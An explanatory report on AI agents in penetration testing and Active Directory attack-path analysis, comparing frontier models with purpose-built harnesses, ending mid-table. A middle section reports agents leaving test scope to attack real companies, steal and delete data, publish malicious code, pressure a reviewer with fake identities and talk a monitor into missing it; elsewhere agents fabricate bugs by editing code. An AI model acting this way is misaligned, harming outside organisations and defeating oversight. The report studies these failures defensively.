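# Purpose-built security tools and direct use of frontier AI models in penetration testing and identity assessment

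## What is the difference between using a frontier model directly and building a security tool around a model?

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The work is slow and requires expertise, and experts are scarce. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites an industry estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have tried to hand parts of the job to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found two papers from 2023 that met its criteria, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

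In direct use, a team gives the task to a leading model running in a general-purpose agent program, such as those programmers use to write code. A purpose-built tool is software written for the particular job, which brings the model the right data, gives it tools, limits what it can access and checks what it reports. Both approaches may use the same model, so they differ in the software around it. Many of the companies that publish findings on how much the model and the software each contribute to the results have a stake in the answer, since some sell models and others sell the software.

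### What each kind of test sets out to show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors "mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses, since two minor ones together may give access that neither gives alone. NIST divides the work into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the client agree on rules and goals, and management approves the test, but no testing takes place. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare it with known vulnerabilities. They then attack, returning to discovery whenever an attack reveals something new. The guide also warns that a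 test can damage or disable the client's systems, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

SpecterOps sells both penetration tests and red-team exercises, and its *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) explains how they differ. Penetration testers do not try to hide, because hiding takes time that they could spend finding more weaknesses. A red team hides, and the defenders do not know that an exercise is under way, so the client learns whether its staff would notice an intruder and remove them.

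Public authorities make about the same distinction. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for banks and other financial firms, lets only a small group inside the firm know about a test. It treats one test every three years as normal, because of the cost. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA of one of its own exercises, gives the aim as assessing detection and response. In NIST's glossary entry for *red team exercise*, the target is an organisation's missions or business processes. The distinction is less clear in practice, though, since the 2008 guide counts the defenders' ability to detect attacks among the things a penetration test can show.

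An AI system that takes over a practice network nobody is monitoring has done something like a penetration test, but this doesn't establish whether a security team would have caught it.

In an "assumed breach" test, the client gives the testers a foothold, such as an ordinary employee's account, and they test what an intruder could do from there. SpecterOps argues that breaking in from outside can take up much of the available time without answering the more useful question of what happens next. Vendors use the term differently. *Assumed Breach* (Lang, 2024), written for the testing firm TrustedSec, treats it as a separate service. In Lang's account, an ordinary internal penetration test looks for as many routes to higher privileges as the testers can find, while an assumed-breach test plays out one scenario, such as a disgruntled employee or a stolen laptop. SpecterOps uses the term for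 both penetration tests and red-team exercises. It is simplest to read the term as naming only the starting point.

### Active Directory and the two hundred accounts

In most large companies, an attacker with that first foothold next encounters Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Happe cites industry studies estimating that over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 use it. It stores every user, computer and group as an object, and permissions link thousands of these objects. Whoever controls Active Directory controls every system it manages, and can often reach the company's cloud services through Entra ID, its cloud counterpart.

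*Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies, gives two reasons why Active Directory is hard to defend. Every ordinary user has enough permission to look for weaknesses, and the relationships between objects are so opaque that intruders sometimes understand them better than the system's owner does.

An attack path is a chain of permissions and sign-ins that leads from one account to control of something more valuable. For example, a company might have two hundred staff accounts and one administrator's account. All two hundred staff accounts belong to a group created to give people access to a shared calendar. Years ago, someone also gave the group the right to manage the administrator's account and forgot to remove it. There are now two hundred attack paths, because each member of staff can go from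 their own account, through the group, to the administrator's account.

The company's software works as its makers intended, so no update from Microsoft will help. A penetration tester who starts from one of the two hundred accounts will find the path from that account, take over the administrator's account and report it. If the company responds by removing only that one account from the group, the other 199 paths remain. An identity assessment is a review of accounts, groups, permissions and trust relationships to find who could gain control of what. The reviewer reads all the permissions together, sees that every path depends on the same permission, and recommends removing it. Removing it closes all two hundred paths without breaking the calendar.

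SpecterOps' *Attack Path Assessments* (2026), a sales sheet, pitches the service to clients whose annual penetration test found an attack path and who wonder whether there are more. It warns that the misconfigurations involved cannot be patched, "as they are not vulnerabilities." A search for software flaws looks for places where a program misbehaves, whereas an identity assessment can find a company wide open to attack even when every program is up to date. The two complement each other, and SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management* recommends running them side by side.

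Specialists call the group's permission in the example a choke point. Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points* defines the term as a node where several attack paths converge, so that one fix can break them all. *Why Choke-Point Analysis Is Essential in Active Directory Security* (Robbins, 2021) compares choke points to the few bridges and tunnels into Manhattan. A driver from Los Angeles can avoid any given city on the way but has to use one of those crossings. Robbins works for SpecterOps and co-created BloodHound, a free tool that maps attack paths.

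Robbins also writes that the average enterprise has "millions or even billions" of attack paths. Such numbers need careful interpretation because paths multiply. Suppose the calendar group had rights over five servers, and each server offered a way to the administrator. The company would then have a thousand paths, but they would all start from the same two hundred accounts. Counting dangerous starting points therefore gives a steadier measure than counting paths.

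Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, used a measure of that kind on a real organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They represented machines, accounts and groups as points in a graph, with arrows showing where control of one gave control of another. They then used an optimisation method to look for small sets of arrows whose removal would cut off the most. An administrator accepted or refused each proposed change, and the program learned from the answers which changes were acceptable. The changes cut by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of the organisation. The easy fixes included over-large group privileges much like the one in the toy example, which can arise when an administrator opens a machine to a big existing group for an event and forgets to close it again. The figure comes from only one organisation. The method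 needed no language model. Once someone has collected the permissions, ordinary graph software can trace the paths, and will trace the same ones every time.

### The model, the agent and the harness

People use "the AI" for three different things. The model is a large file of numbers. A program called an inference engine uses those numbers to turn incoming text into outgoing text, which is all a model can do by itself. *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era*, by a tester at Include Security, a firm that sells penetration tests, points out that the model does not change during use. When a chatbot appears to remember an earlier message, other software has stored the message and sent it to the model again.

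An agent is a model run in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools it may request, such as reading a file or running a scan. The model replies with a request in a fixed format. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools or the program reaches a limit. Early systems lacked this loop. He and colleagues recount that with PentestGPT, a research prototype from 2023, the model suggested each step and a person typed the commands and pasted back the results. Happe traces the change to two abilities that models gained soon afterwards, calling tools and answering in a format that other software can read.

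The harness is all the software around the model. It includes the loop, the tools and the store of earlier messages, and may add data, limits and checks on the output. A harness can be a short script or a very large application. Every agent has one, so even someone who uses a model "directly" as an agent is using a harness. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files, run commands and summarise conversations that grow too long for the model to take in. Someone who asks it to test an application is relying on a harness designed for programming.

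Direct use and purpose-built tools are therefore two ends of a scale. A general coding agent with no extra help is near the direct-use end. Adding a page of security instructions moves it slightly toward the other end, and adding a script that feeds it one file at a time moves it further. Near the far end are products with their own database of a company's permissions and their own validator, a check outside the model that confirms whether a reported finding is real. Direct use by an expert also differs from direct use by a beginner, because an expert who keeps telling the agent to carry on, or asks it for proof, is doing by hand what a harness would do in code.

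### Three labels for models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and customers usually use it through its maker's service. This requires sending data to the maker, and Include Security reports that some of its clients forbid this. Makers can also refuse security tasks, though some run trusted-access programmes that relax the refusals for vetted users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the data can stay on those machines.

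Security-tuned models have had further training for this kind of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a commercial example. Happe noted in 2025 that academic work on penetration testing had passed over such models because their makers did not publish them or because they could not call tools. That has begun to change. He and colleagues describe a group of newer systems whose makers train a model by having it attack practice targets and rewarding it whenever a program confirms that an attack succeeded. Many of these start from open-weight models, so a model can be both open-weight and security-tuned.

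### Why the two contributions are hard to separate

The tester at Include Security ran a small experiment between April and July 2026 that shows the difficulty. The firm screens job applicants with a small web application full of vulnerabilities, and applicants have to find and demonstrate enough of them. The firm keeps a list of the vulnerabilities. It has never released the source code, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

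The tester first tried Claude Code, once with its ready-made security review and once with a one-sentence request. Both attempts found real flaws and reported no false positives, but they stopped too early to pass. The tester then wrote a simple script that took the model through the code file by file and accepted a finding only with reproducible proof. With that script, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed in 51 minutes, for $29.

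The results so far suggest that the harness matters most, but the results also varied widely when the tester kept the script and changed the model. GPT-5.4 found half of the ten vulnerabilities Opus had found, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found one. The tester attributed the gap mostly to the script, which happened to suit Opus, rather than to the models. There is some evidence for this, because the slightly newer GPT-5.5 found every high-risk and critical flaw in the same application when it ran in a different harness. That evidence is weak, since both the model and the harness had changed. The tester also mentions that coaching Claude Code by hand could match the script's results.

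One person tested one application without repeating any runs, and the tester says the results are not a ranking of models. The results do cast doubt on attributing separate shares of a score to the model and the harness, because the value of each seems to depend on the other.

Industry opinion is less cautious. CyberScoop's *Forget the model*, a July 2026 news article, argues that the harness matters most. Its main evidence is from the security company Cato Networks, which put GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber into its own harness and completed attacks from start to finish in six simulated scenarios, sometimes in as little as 40 minutes. The agent did best when the harness gave it suitable context. However, the article gives no result for the same models without Cato's harness, and everyone it quotes works for a company that builds harnesses. The survey by He and colleagues, which isn't promoting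 a product, concludes that specialised systems gain efficiency, mostly on narrow classes of task, and that the gains are hard to compare because each field uses its own tests.

The answer also matters for uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with other available means. If most of the ability comes from the frontier models, their makers can limit attackers by controlling access, but if a good harness can supply much of it, an attacker with a downloaded model and some engineering skill may not need access to a frontier model.

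## What does a purpose-built tool add to the model?

*Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects website traffic, searched its own software for flaws. The company began with about 450 lines of written instructions, which a coding agent followed in one session on one repository (the store of code for a program or part of one). The agent found real bugs, but a single run found only about half as many as several runs combined, and mostly the simpler ones. Over about six weeks, Cloudflare turned the instructions into a harness that covers 128 repositories.

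The harness looks for bugs in source code rather than doing penetration tests, but it is a useful example because most of its parts address a failure the company had already run into. About an hour into a session, the agent would fill its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and lose the bugs it had found earlier. After a crash, it had to start over. An agent working on one repository also could not see the other programs that used that repository's code.

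### Tools, records and context

A model calls a tool by writing text, which can contain errors. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PentestGPT v2, a successor to the 2023 prototype. Its harness gives the model an exact description of the inputs that each of 38 security tools accepts. The harness also checks every request before running it and converts the output into a fixed form, so the model does not have to find the result in raw text.

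Giving agents more tools does not always help. *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* (Hopper, 2026) reports that when SpecterOps connected AI agents to BloodHound, the attack-path mapper, offering them more of its functions did not automatically make them better analysts. The company's improved design offered fewer. Cloudflare's engineers connected Semgrep, a program that scans code for known bad patterns, to every stage, but the bug-hunting agents never used it in a month of runs. A sealed environment in which the agents could compile pieces of code and try to crash them improved results most. The agents' most-used tool was a "wishlist" for requesting things they lacked, such as a particular operating system, which has collected 25,472 entries.

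The harness also records what the agents have learned, because without a record they repeat work. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested models of the GPT-4 generation and found that agents reissued commands they had already completed, mostly in systems whose memory was split between components. Cloudflare's harness writes every finding to a database as it arrives, so a crash loses only the task in progress. PentestGPT v2 stores machines, services, accounts and weaknesses in a similar way, and gives the model the relevant entries when it returns to a target.

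Putting everything back into the context would defeat the purpose, because models perform worse as it fills. In a controlled test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. Cloudflare keeps each agent's context window less than a quarter full.

Ordinary code can do much of the selecting. For example, Cloudflare needs to know which of 13,841 findings describe the same bug. Checking every pair would take about 96 million comparisons, so a conventional program indexes the findings by file, function and a few other features, and gives the model a short list of likely matches for each one. Identity assessment has the same problem on a larger scale because it starts with a whole company's permissions.

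### Dividing the work and writing down expertise

A single agent tends to follow one idea at a time, so Cloudflare splits the work among agents that map the program, agents that each look for one kind of flaw, and agents that check the results. An agent that finds something worth pursuing outside its own task can start another agent to investigate it. Roughly 9% of all tasks start this way.

The case for dividing work among agents is weaker than the case for tools or records, because the agents then have to pass information to each other. Huang and colleagues found that the systems built from several components did well on some tasks, but gaps in coordination and memory held them back on others. PentestGPT v2 uses a single agent. Cloudflare says it splits the work partly to keep each agent's context small, and a security team with one small target may not need to do this.

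Written skills address a different weakness, which is that a model may be able to use the tools but not approach the job as a practitioner would. Outflank's *Red Team AI Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a file of reusable instructions, references and examples, sometimes with scripts attached. A plugin packages skills so that a program such as Claude Code can install them, often together with a connection to outside tools or data. Outflank sells software for simulating attackers and contributed to SpecterOps Skills, a public collection that SpecterOps released in September 2026.

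According to Hopper, SpecterOps' head of engineering, the collection held 79 skills in August, grouped into 26 plugin families, along with 22 definitions of roles such as code reviewer or report writer. Each skill covers one limited task and lists what the model should look at first, which references matter, which steps need a person's approval and how to verify the result. Someone who understands the subject has to review and own the material, even if a model drafted it. Three of the 26 families did not yet have usable, reviewed content. Hopper gives no measurements of how much the skills improve an agent's work. Both companies say the skills assist practitioners, who still make the important decisions.

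A skill is only text that the model reads, so it can make some behaviour more likely but cannot stop the model from doing something else. The remaining parts of a harness exist because of this limitation.

### Checking the results

Agents that look for bugs can write convincing reports of bugs that do not exist. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code so that an attack would work, then reported the flaw they had created. In other cases, they reported a flaw after showing only that a function designed to run commands did so.

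The harness makes such reports harder to file. An agent must first state who the attacker would be and what boundary the flaw would let them cross. It must also supply a proposed fix and a test that demonstrates the flaw in the unedited code. A conventional program checks that the files named in the report exist. A separate validator agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding.

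Any flaw that survives goes to a second system, which uses a different model to check whether an attacker could reach it in Cloudflare's live services. Cloudflare's description of this second model as an unbiased judge is too strong, because two models can make the same mistakes. The company gives no figure for how often these two do.

By June 2026 the bug-hunting agents had produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 reports that were low-risk or concerned the wrong repository left 7,245 for engineers to act on. This figure counts reports that passed the filters, not bugs that engineers later confirmed. The share of candidates rejected at validation fell over time from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare credits better background information from the agents that map each program, but the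 rate would also fall if the validator had become too lenient. The company does not estimate how many bugs it misses, because nobody has a complete list to compare against.

Cloudflare's harness can write and test a fix, but as a final check, an engineer must review the change before it joins the main code. The company requires this because, it says, a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug and quietly break some unrelated feature. The drawback is that reviewing and releasing fixes is now the bottleneck for Cloudflare's engineers, who used to spend their effort finding bugs.

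### Which failures do better tools remove?

Cloudflare did not publish a comparison with and without each part. Deng and colleagues came closer to one for penetration testing by collecting 40 failed runs from each of five existing systems and having two researchers classify what went wrong.

In 42% of the 200 failures, the agent had the right approach but could not carry it out because it lacked a tool or some piece of knowledge, used the wrong syntax, or misread the output. In the other 58%, the agent had already shown that it could use its tools but managed the attack poorly. It lost information found earlier in the run, such as a password (18% of all failures), committed to one route before looking for easier ones (16%), struck a poor balance between gathering information and acting on it (12%), or completed individual steps without combining them into an attack (12%).

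Agents mostly failed short tasks for practical reasons and long tasks because of poor planning. On XBOW, a set of 104 web-security exercises that usually take one to three steps, better tooling resolved 68% of failures. On GOAD, a practice Active Directory network of five machines where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of which tools the agent had.

The researchers then built PentestGPT v2 and measured it as they added one part after another, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout.

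| Harness | Web exercises solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Active Directory machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With structured tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planning added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Structured tools gave the largest gain on the web exercises and none on Active Directory. The planning component estimates how hard each route is from the number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, how full the context window is and the record of success so far, and it abandons routes that look hopeless. In a separate comparison, such difficulty estimates cut the planning failure rate from 58% to 27%.

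So when a model plans badly, software outside the model can make up for some of it. Deng and colleagues go further and attribute all the planning failures to agents' inability to judge how difficult a task is while they are doing it. The table only partly supports this, because on Active Directory the memory component and the planner each added one machine, and that is a small difference to base a theory on. The components were also added cumulatively, so the tools may have been necessary for the planner to work even if they contributed nothing on Active Directory by themselves.

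Some failures remained even with all of these additions. On one practice machine, the only way in was through a communication protocol with no public documentation. The planner stopped after three failed attempts, as designed. It could not distinguish a merely difficult task from one that needed a new idea.

### Why instructions cannot enforce the scope

A penetration test is lawful because the client has agreed to it, and the agreement covers only certain systems. The easiest way to give an agent those limits is to write them in its prompt, but several incidents in 2026 gave testers reasons not to rely on the prompt alone.

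In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a piece of secret text from a target machine. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal for such tests.

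Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

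In July, when Anthropic knew of three of these cases, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed them mainly to the harness and operational mistakes. By September, Anthropic also blamed the models for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for being willing to cause harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make this less plausible, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

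The prompts in the four cases contained no explicit rule about scope, so none of the cases shows a model breaking one. Clear instructions would probably have helped. When Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's later recreations are better evidence that instructions are not enough. They included an exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's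 AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they can tell when they are in a test. Whatever the cause, few clients would hire a tester who went outside the agreed systems 30% of the time.

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

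An agent can also do damage without leaving the agreed systems. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student pilot at Stanford, Ho ran four small models once on each of two simulated targets, with rules of engagement in every prompt. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 known flaws in a business website and exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. Claude Haiku found 8 of 10 flaws in a simulated water-treatment plant, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks for normal operation during the test. The other two models caused no such harm, but they found almost nothing. Eight runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that an agent can do a good deal of damage even when its prompt contains the rules.

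A limit outside the model does not depend on how the model interprets its situation. If the network passes traffic only to addresses the client has agreed to, a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation still cannot reach any others. But someone has to set the limit up correctly, and in the four Anthropic cases nobody had. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The company now asks outside testers to verify the network isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for one elsewhere. Prompts should state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment, which could be false. A separate monitor should watch each run and end it if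 the agent goes out of scope.

Monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incident records, one that reads a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own tests. Even a correctly sealed environment may have a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

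### Do stronger models need less of this?

Many parts of a harness were built to compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Deng and colleagues give several examples. The original PentestGPT summarised its conversations because models could take in little text, but some now accept a million tokens (pieces of words). Designers split work among specialised agents because models followed long instructions poorly, and added searchable manuals because models lacked knowledge of security tools. As models improve, each of these additions helps less.

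The five older systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web exercises with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The worst system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the best one with GPT-4o, so a team that had spent a year improving its harness could have gained more by waiting for the new model.

In Deng and colleagues' tests, the gap between the systems narrowed from 12 percentage points to 9. It was 11 when they later tested four of the same systems with GPT-5.2 in its extended-reasoning mode. Their claim that the gap shrank by more than half overstates the change, because they measure it relative to the weakest system's score, which had risen. On Active Directory, the one specialised system, Cochise, kept its lead with GPT-5, taking over two machines while the others took over one.

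Cloudflare says "the harness is the bit that lasts", and designed its own so that engineers can replace the model at any time. This is useful because different models find different bugs, and a supplier can withdraw a model or change how it behaves. But Cloudflare also advises starting with a skill and adding a stage only when its absence is slowing the team down. It says a minimal harness needs only mapping, hunting and validation stages, a database, and a validator that cannot file findings. This advice fits the evidence better than a general claim that the harness lasts. Connecting Semgrep was wasted effort, but limiting how much text each agent takes in was still useful in mid-2026, even though context windows had grown much larger.

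Limits on scope are different, because they do not make up for a lack of ability. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. When Mythos 5 went out of scope, it got into a security company's database, which a weaker agent probably could not have done.

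## How do teams build tools for identity assessment?

Much of an identity assessment can be done without a language model. For BloodHound, SpecterOps' mapping tool, a separate program first collects a copy of a company's accounts, groups, computers and permissions. BloodHound stores them as a graph like Dunagan, Zheng and Simon's, with arrows showing what controls what, and uses ordinary graph search to find the paths an attacker could follow.

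In the company with the forgotten calendar group, a search could start at the administrator's account and work backwards. It first looks for anything with an arrow pointing at that account and finds the calendar group. It then does the same for the group and finds the two hundred staff accounts. The search stops when a round finds nothing new, and by then it has found every account with a route to the administrator. Any mistakes come from the data, for example when the collecting program missed a permission or someone changed one afterwards.

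Conventional software can also suggest what to fix. *Our Solution*, a page about BloodHound's paid Enterprise version, describes software that measures how much each point contributes to attack paths and ranks choke points by how much risk fixing each would remove. For the calendar group, a program can delete the group's arrow, repeat the search and confirm that no staff account still reaches the administrator.

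The search has to come before the model because the graphs are so large. SpecterOps' *Secure your AI Enterprise* advertises 110 million identities and 650 billion attack paths but doesn't state how many companies these figures cover. Even a model that accepts a million tokens could not read a list of those identities, let alone the paths. A model can help people query the graph, decide which results matter, explain them to colleagues and plan what to do next.

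### Turning questions into queries

BloodHound is hard for beginners. In SpecterOps' *Chatting with Your Attack Paths* (2025), the consultant Matthew Nickerson recalls loading the data from an early penetration test and panicking at the amount of it. Nickerson built a connector that lets people ask about the data in plain English while a model queries BloodHound. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside tools. Nickerson recommended it only for lab or example data. A real company's graph shows how to take over the company, and the first version of the connector worked through Claude Desktop, which sends data to Anthropic.

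A year later, SpecterOps' *BloodHound MCP, One Year Later* (2026) explained what Nickerson had got wrong. The connector had grown to 100 tools, roughly one for each operation in BloodHound's API, and the model received a description of every tool with every request. These descriptions and the standing instructions took up 19,016 tokens before the user asked anything, and a colleague used up Claude's free allowance in a couple of queries.

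Nickerson merged similar tools. Ten tools for looking up a user became one, with a setting for the kind of information wanted. If the model enters an invalid kind, the error message lists the valid ones so that it can try again. The redesigned connector has 13 tools and uses 5,721 tokens. Using fewer tokens is especially useful for models that run on a company's own machines. These models let the company keep its graph private but can often handle less text at once.

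Getting models to write correct queries was harder. BloodHound uses Cypher, a general language for searching graphs, but it supports only part of Cypher and has its own names for things. Models therefore wrote queries that looked right but failed or returned the wrong result. Users can see when a query fails, but if a badly written query runs and finds nothing, they may conclude that the company is safe.

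Nickerson first tried to put all the rules in the prompt, which became too long. The current prompt is shorter and has instructions for when to load reference pages, including a library of queries known to work. Nickerson wants the model to be an "attack-path navigator instead of a Cypher author." This division of work seems sensible because a person can test a stored query once and reuse it, whereas a newly written query could be wrong each time. Nickerson measured how many tokens the redesign saved but not how often the answers were right, so the gain in accuracy is a practitioner's judgement.

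### Deciding which paths to close

In *SpecterOps and OpenAI* (2026), Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, argues that BloodHound already maps attack paths well and that the remaining problem is deciding which to close first. An attacker may not take the shortest path, because the choice depends on which passwords they can get, which systems the defenders are watching and which permissions become dangerous only in combination. Atkinson wants models to rank paths as an attacker would, and SpecterOps is using OpenAI's models to work on this.

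The company wants agents to recommend fixes, explaining which paths carry the most risk and what change would remove them. It also wants to find groups of systems that need protecting together. For example, a business that handles card payments should keep the systems involved in one well-defined area, but years of mergers and migrations may have scattered them across the network unnoticed. In June 2026 Atkinson presented both efforts as work in progress and gave no results.

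There is a reasonable case for using a model here, because some of the relevant information is in policies and other written documents, which graph search cannot use until someone has turned it into data. In July, SpecterOps (2026) announced BloodHound Hunter, which lets customers connect their own AI agents and sources of knowledge to BloodHound's findings. The agents can then rank fixes for each customer and explain them in language that executives understand.

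It is less clear how much customers need a model to rank individual paths. Removing the calendar group's permission closes all two hundred paths, so nobody has to decide which is worst. The harder decision is often whether a fix would disrupt the business, and Atkinson leaves that to people. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon's 2009 program had already learned something about which changes administrators would accept, without using a language model. A ranking is also harder to check than a path, because anyone can confirm that a chain of permissions exists, but there is no known correct answer for which chain an attacker would choose.

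SpecterOps runs experiments of this kind in a programme called GhostWorks. According to *Introducing GhostWorks*, the company tests new AI abilities on real identity-security problems, then decides whether each experiment should become a product feature, a research project, an open or internal tool, or "a documented failure." Companies that sell security software have little reason to advertise their failures, but if SpecterOps publishes its failures as well as documenting them, its successes could be easier to interpret. It has promised a series of posts, beginning with one on improving prompts automatically.

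SpecterOps also has a commercial interest in the models. In November 2026, it joined OpenAI's partner network to bring OpenAI's security-testing capabilities to its customers. It therefore benefits if customers conclude that they need both a good graph and a frontier model, which may well be true.

### Sage and the step from reading to acting

A penetration test changes things on a client's network, while reading a graph does not. In *Sage*, Van Tuyl (2026) introduced an open-source assistant for assumed-breach tests that plans tasks, uses BloodHound and waits for a person's approval. SpecterOps released it in November 2026 as part of Mythic, its free platform for running such tests. Testers use Mythic to direct the programs they have placed on a client's machines and track the results.

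According to the earlier documentation in SpecterOps' *Sage*, the assistant runs on the testers' own Mythic server rather than the client's machines, and it can use models from several suppliers or a local one. Testers who have promised to keep a client's data in-house can therefore still use it if a local model is good enough.

A planner with access to BloodHound can look up what an account can reach in a graph of permissions before proposing a step. An agent exploring a network by itself has to discover those permissions piece by piece and remember them, which agents often fail to do. The graph is a snapshot, though, so a path in it may have closed since the data was collected.

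The approval step is fairly new. According to the notes to an earlier version, which survive in a public copy of *Sage*'s code, the tool should not be used in production because it had no controls on the commands it issued and no human in the loop. Mythic also gave AI models too much freedom. Thomas (2026) explains in *Mythic 4 Public Beta* that connecting a model to the previous version gave it full control of a user's account, except for any commands the testers had specifically blocked.

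Mythic 4, which entered public testing in August 2026, lets testers give each AI chat a separate set of permissions. An assistant that only summarises results can have read-only access. Mythic enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model following instructions. Its design also stops an assistant from creating a credential with more access than its own. Testers can also see what the assistant and any helper agents are doing.

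These controls still leave some gaps. The permissions Thomas describes cover kinds of data and action within Mythic, such as reading files or issuing tasks, but do not by themselves limit the assistant to the client's in-scope machines. An assistant with permission to issue tasks could propose one against the wrong machine, and the tester would have to notice. Mythic's documentation lists approval requests before any tool that can make changes, but whether they appear depends on the assistant the team has installed. Approval also works only if the person reads the request, which may become less likely after dozens of requests in a day. Network limits like those discussed earlier would still be useful.

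### Joining several identity systems

Active Directory rarely holds all of a company's accounts. One employee may have a personnel record, a sign-in with an identity provider such as Okta, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) role and a GitHub account, with no shared identifier. When the employee leaves, someone may close the sign-in but forget the GitHub account. Checking only the identity provider or only GitHub would not reveal the mistake.

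SpecterOps is adding more systems to the graph. In February, Techzine's *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub, and Mac environments* (2026) reported that the paid version of BloodHound could now cover all three, and SpecterOps added AWS in July. Once engineers have defined how two systems connect, graph search can follow a path from one to the other. However, adding systems can make queries harder for the model to write, because the structure of the data may be new to it. Nickerson names this as the next problem for the connector.

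Sola Security, which sells an AI agent for questions about a company's systems, has measured how much it helps to tell a model how the systems connect. Its earlier test, *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (2026), covered one platform at a time. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) has 50 questions that each need data from more than one system, such as which people who had left the company still had GitHub access. The data came from a live business environment with eight systems, including Okta, AWS and Google Workspace. AI agents drafted the questions, a program discarded any whose reference query did not run, and a human expert checked the rest.

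The researchers ran Sola's agent with four frontier models, each at five levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent could query the data but had to discover what the tables contained. The researchers then added descriptions of the tables, example queries from Sola's library, and Sola's Security Graph, a map of how records in one system correspond to records in another. The agent attempted each question five times for each of the 20 combinations of model and level of help. The judges were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not ideal because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the four models being tested. They gave each answer no credit, half credit or full credit, and the most common mark became the score.

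| What the agent received | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the data only | 54 | 58 | 53 | 58 |
| Table descriptions | 62 | 65 | 64 | 68 |
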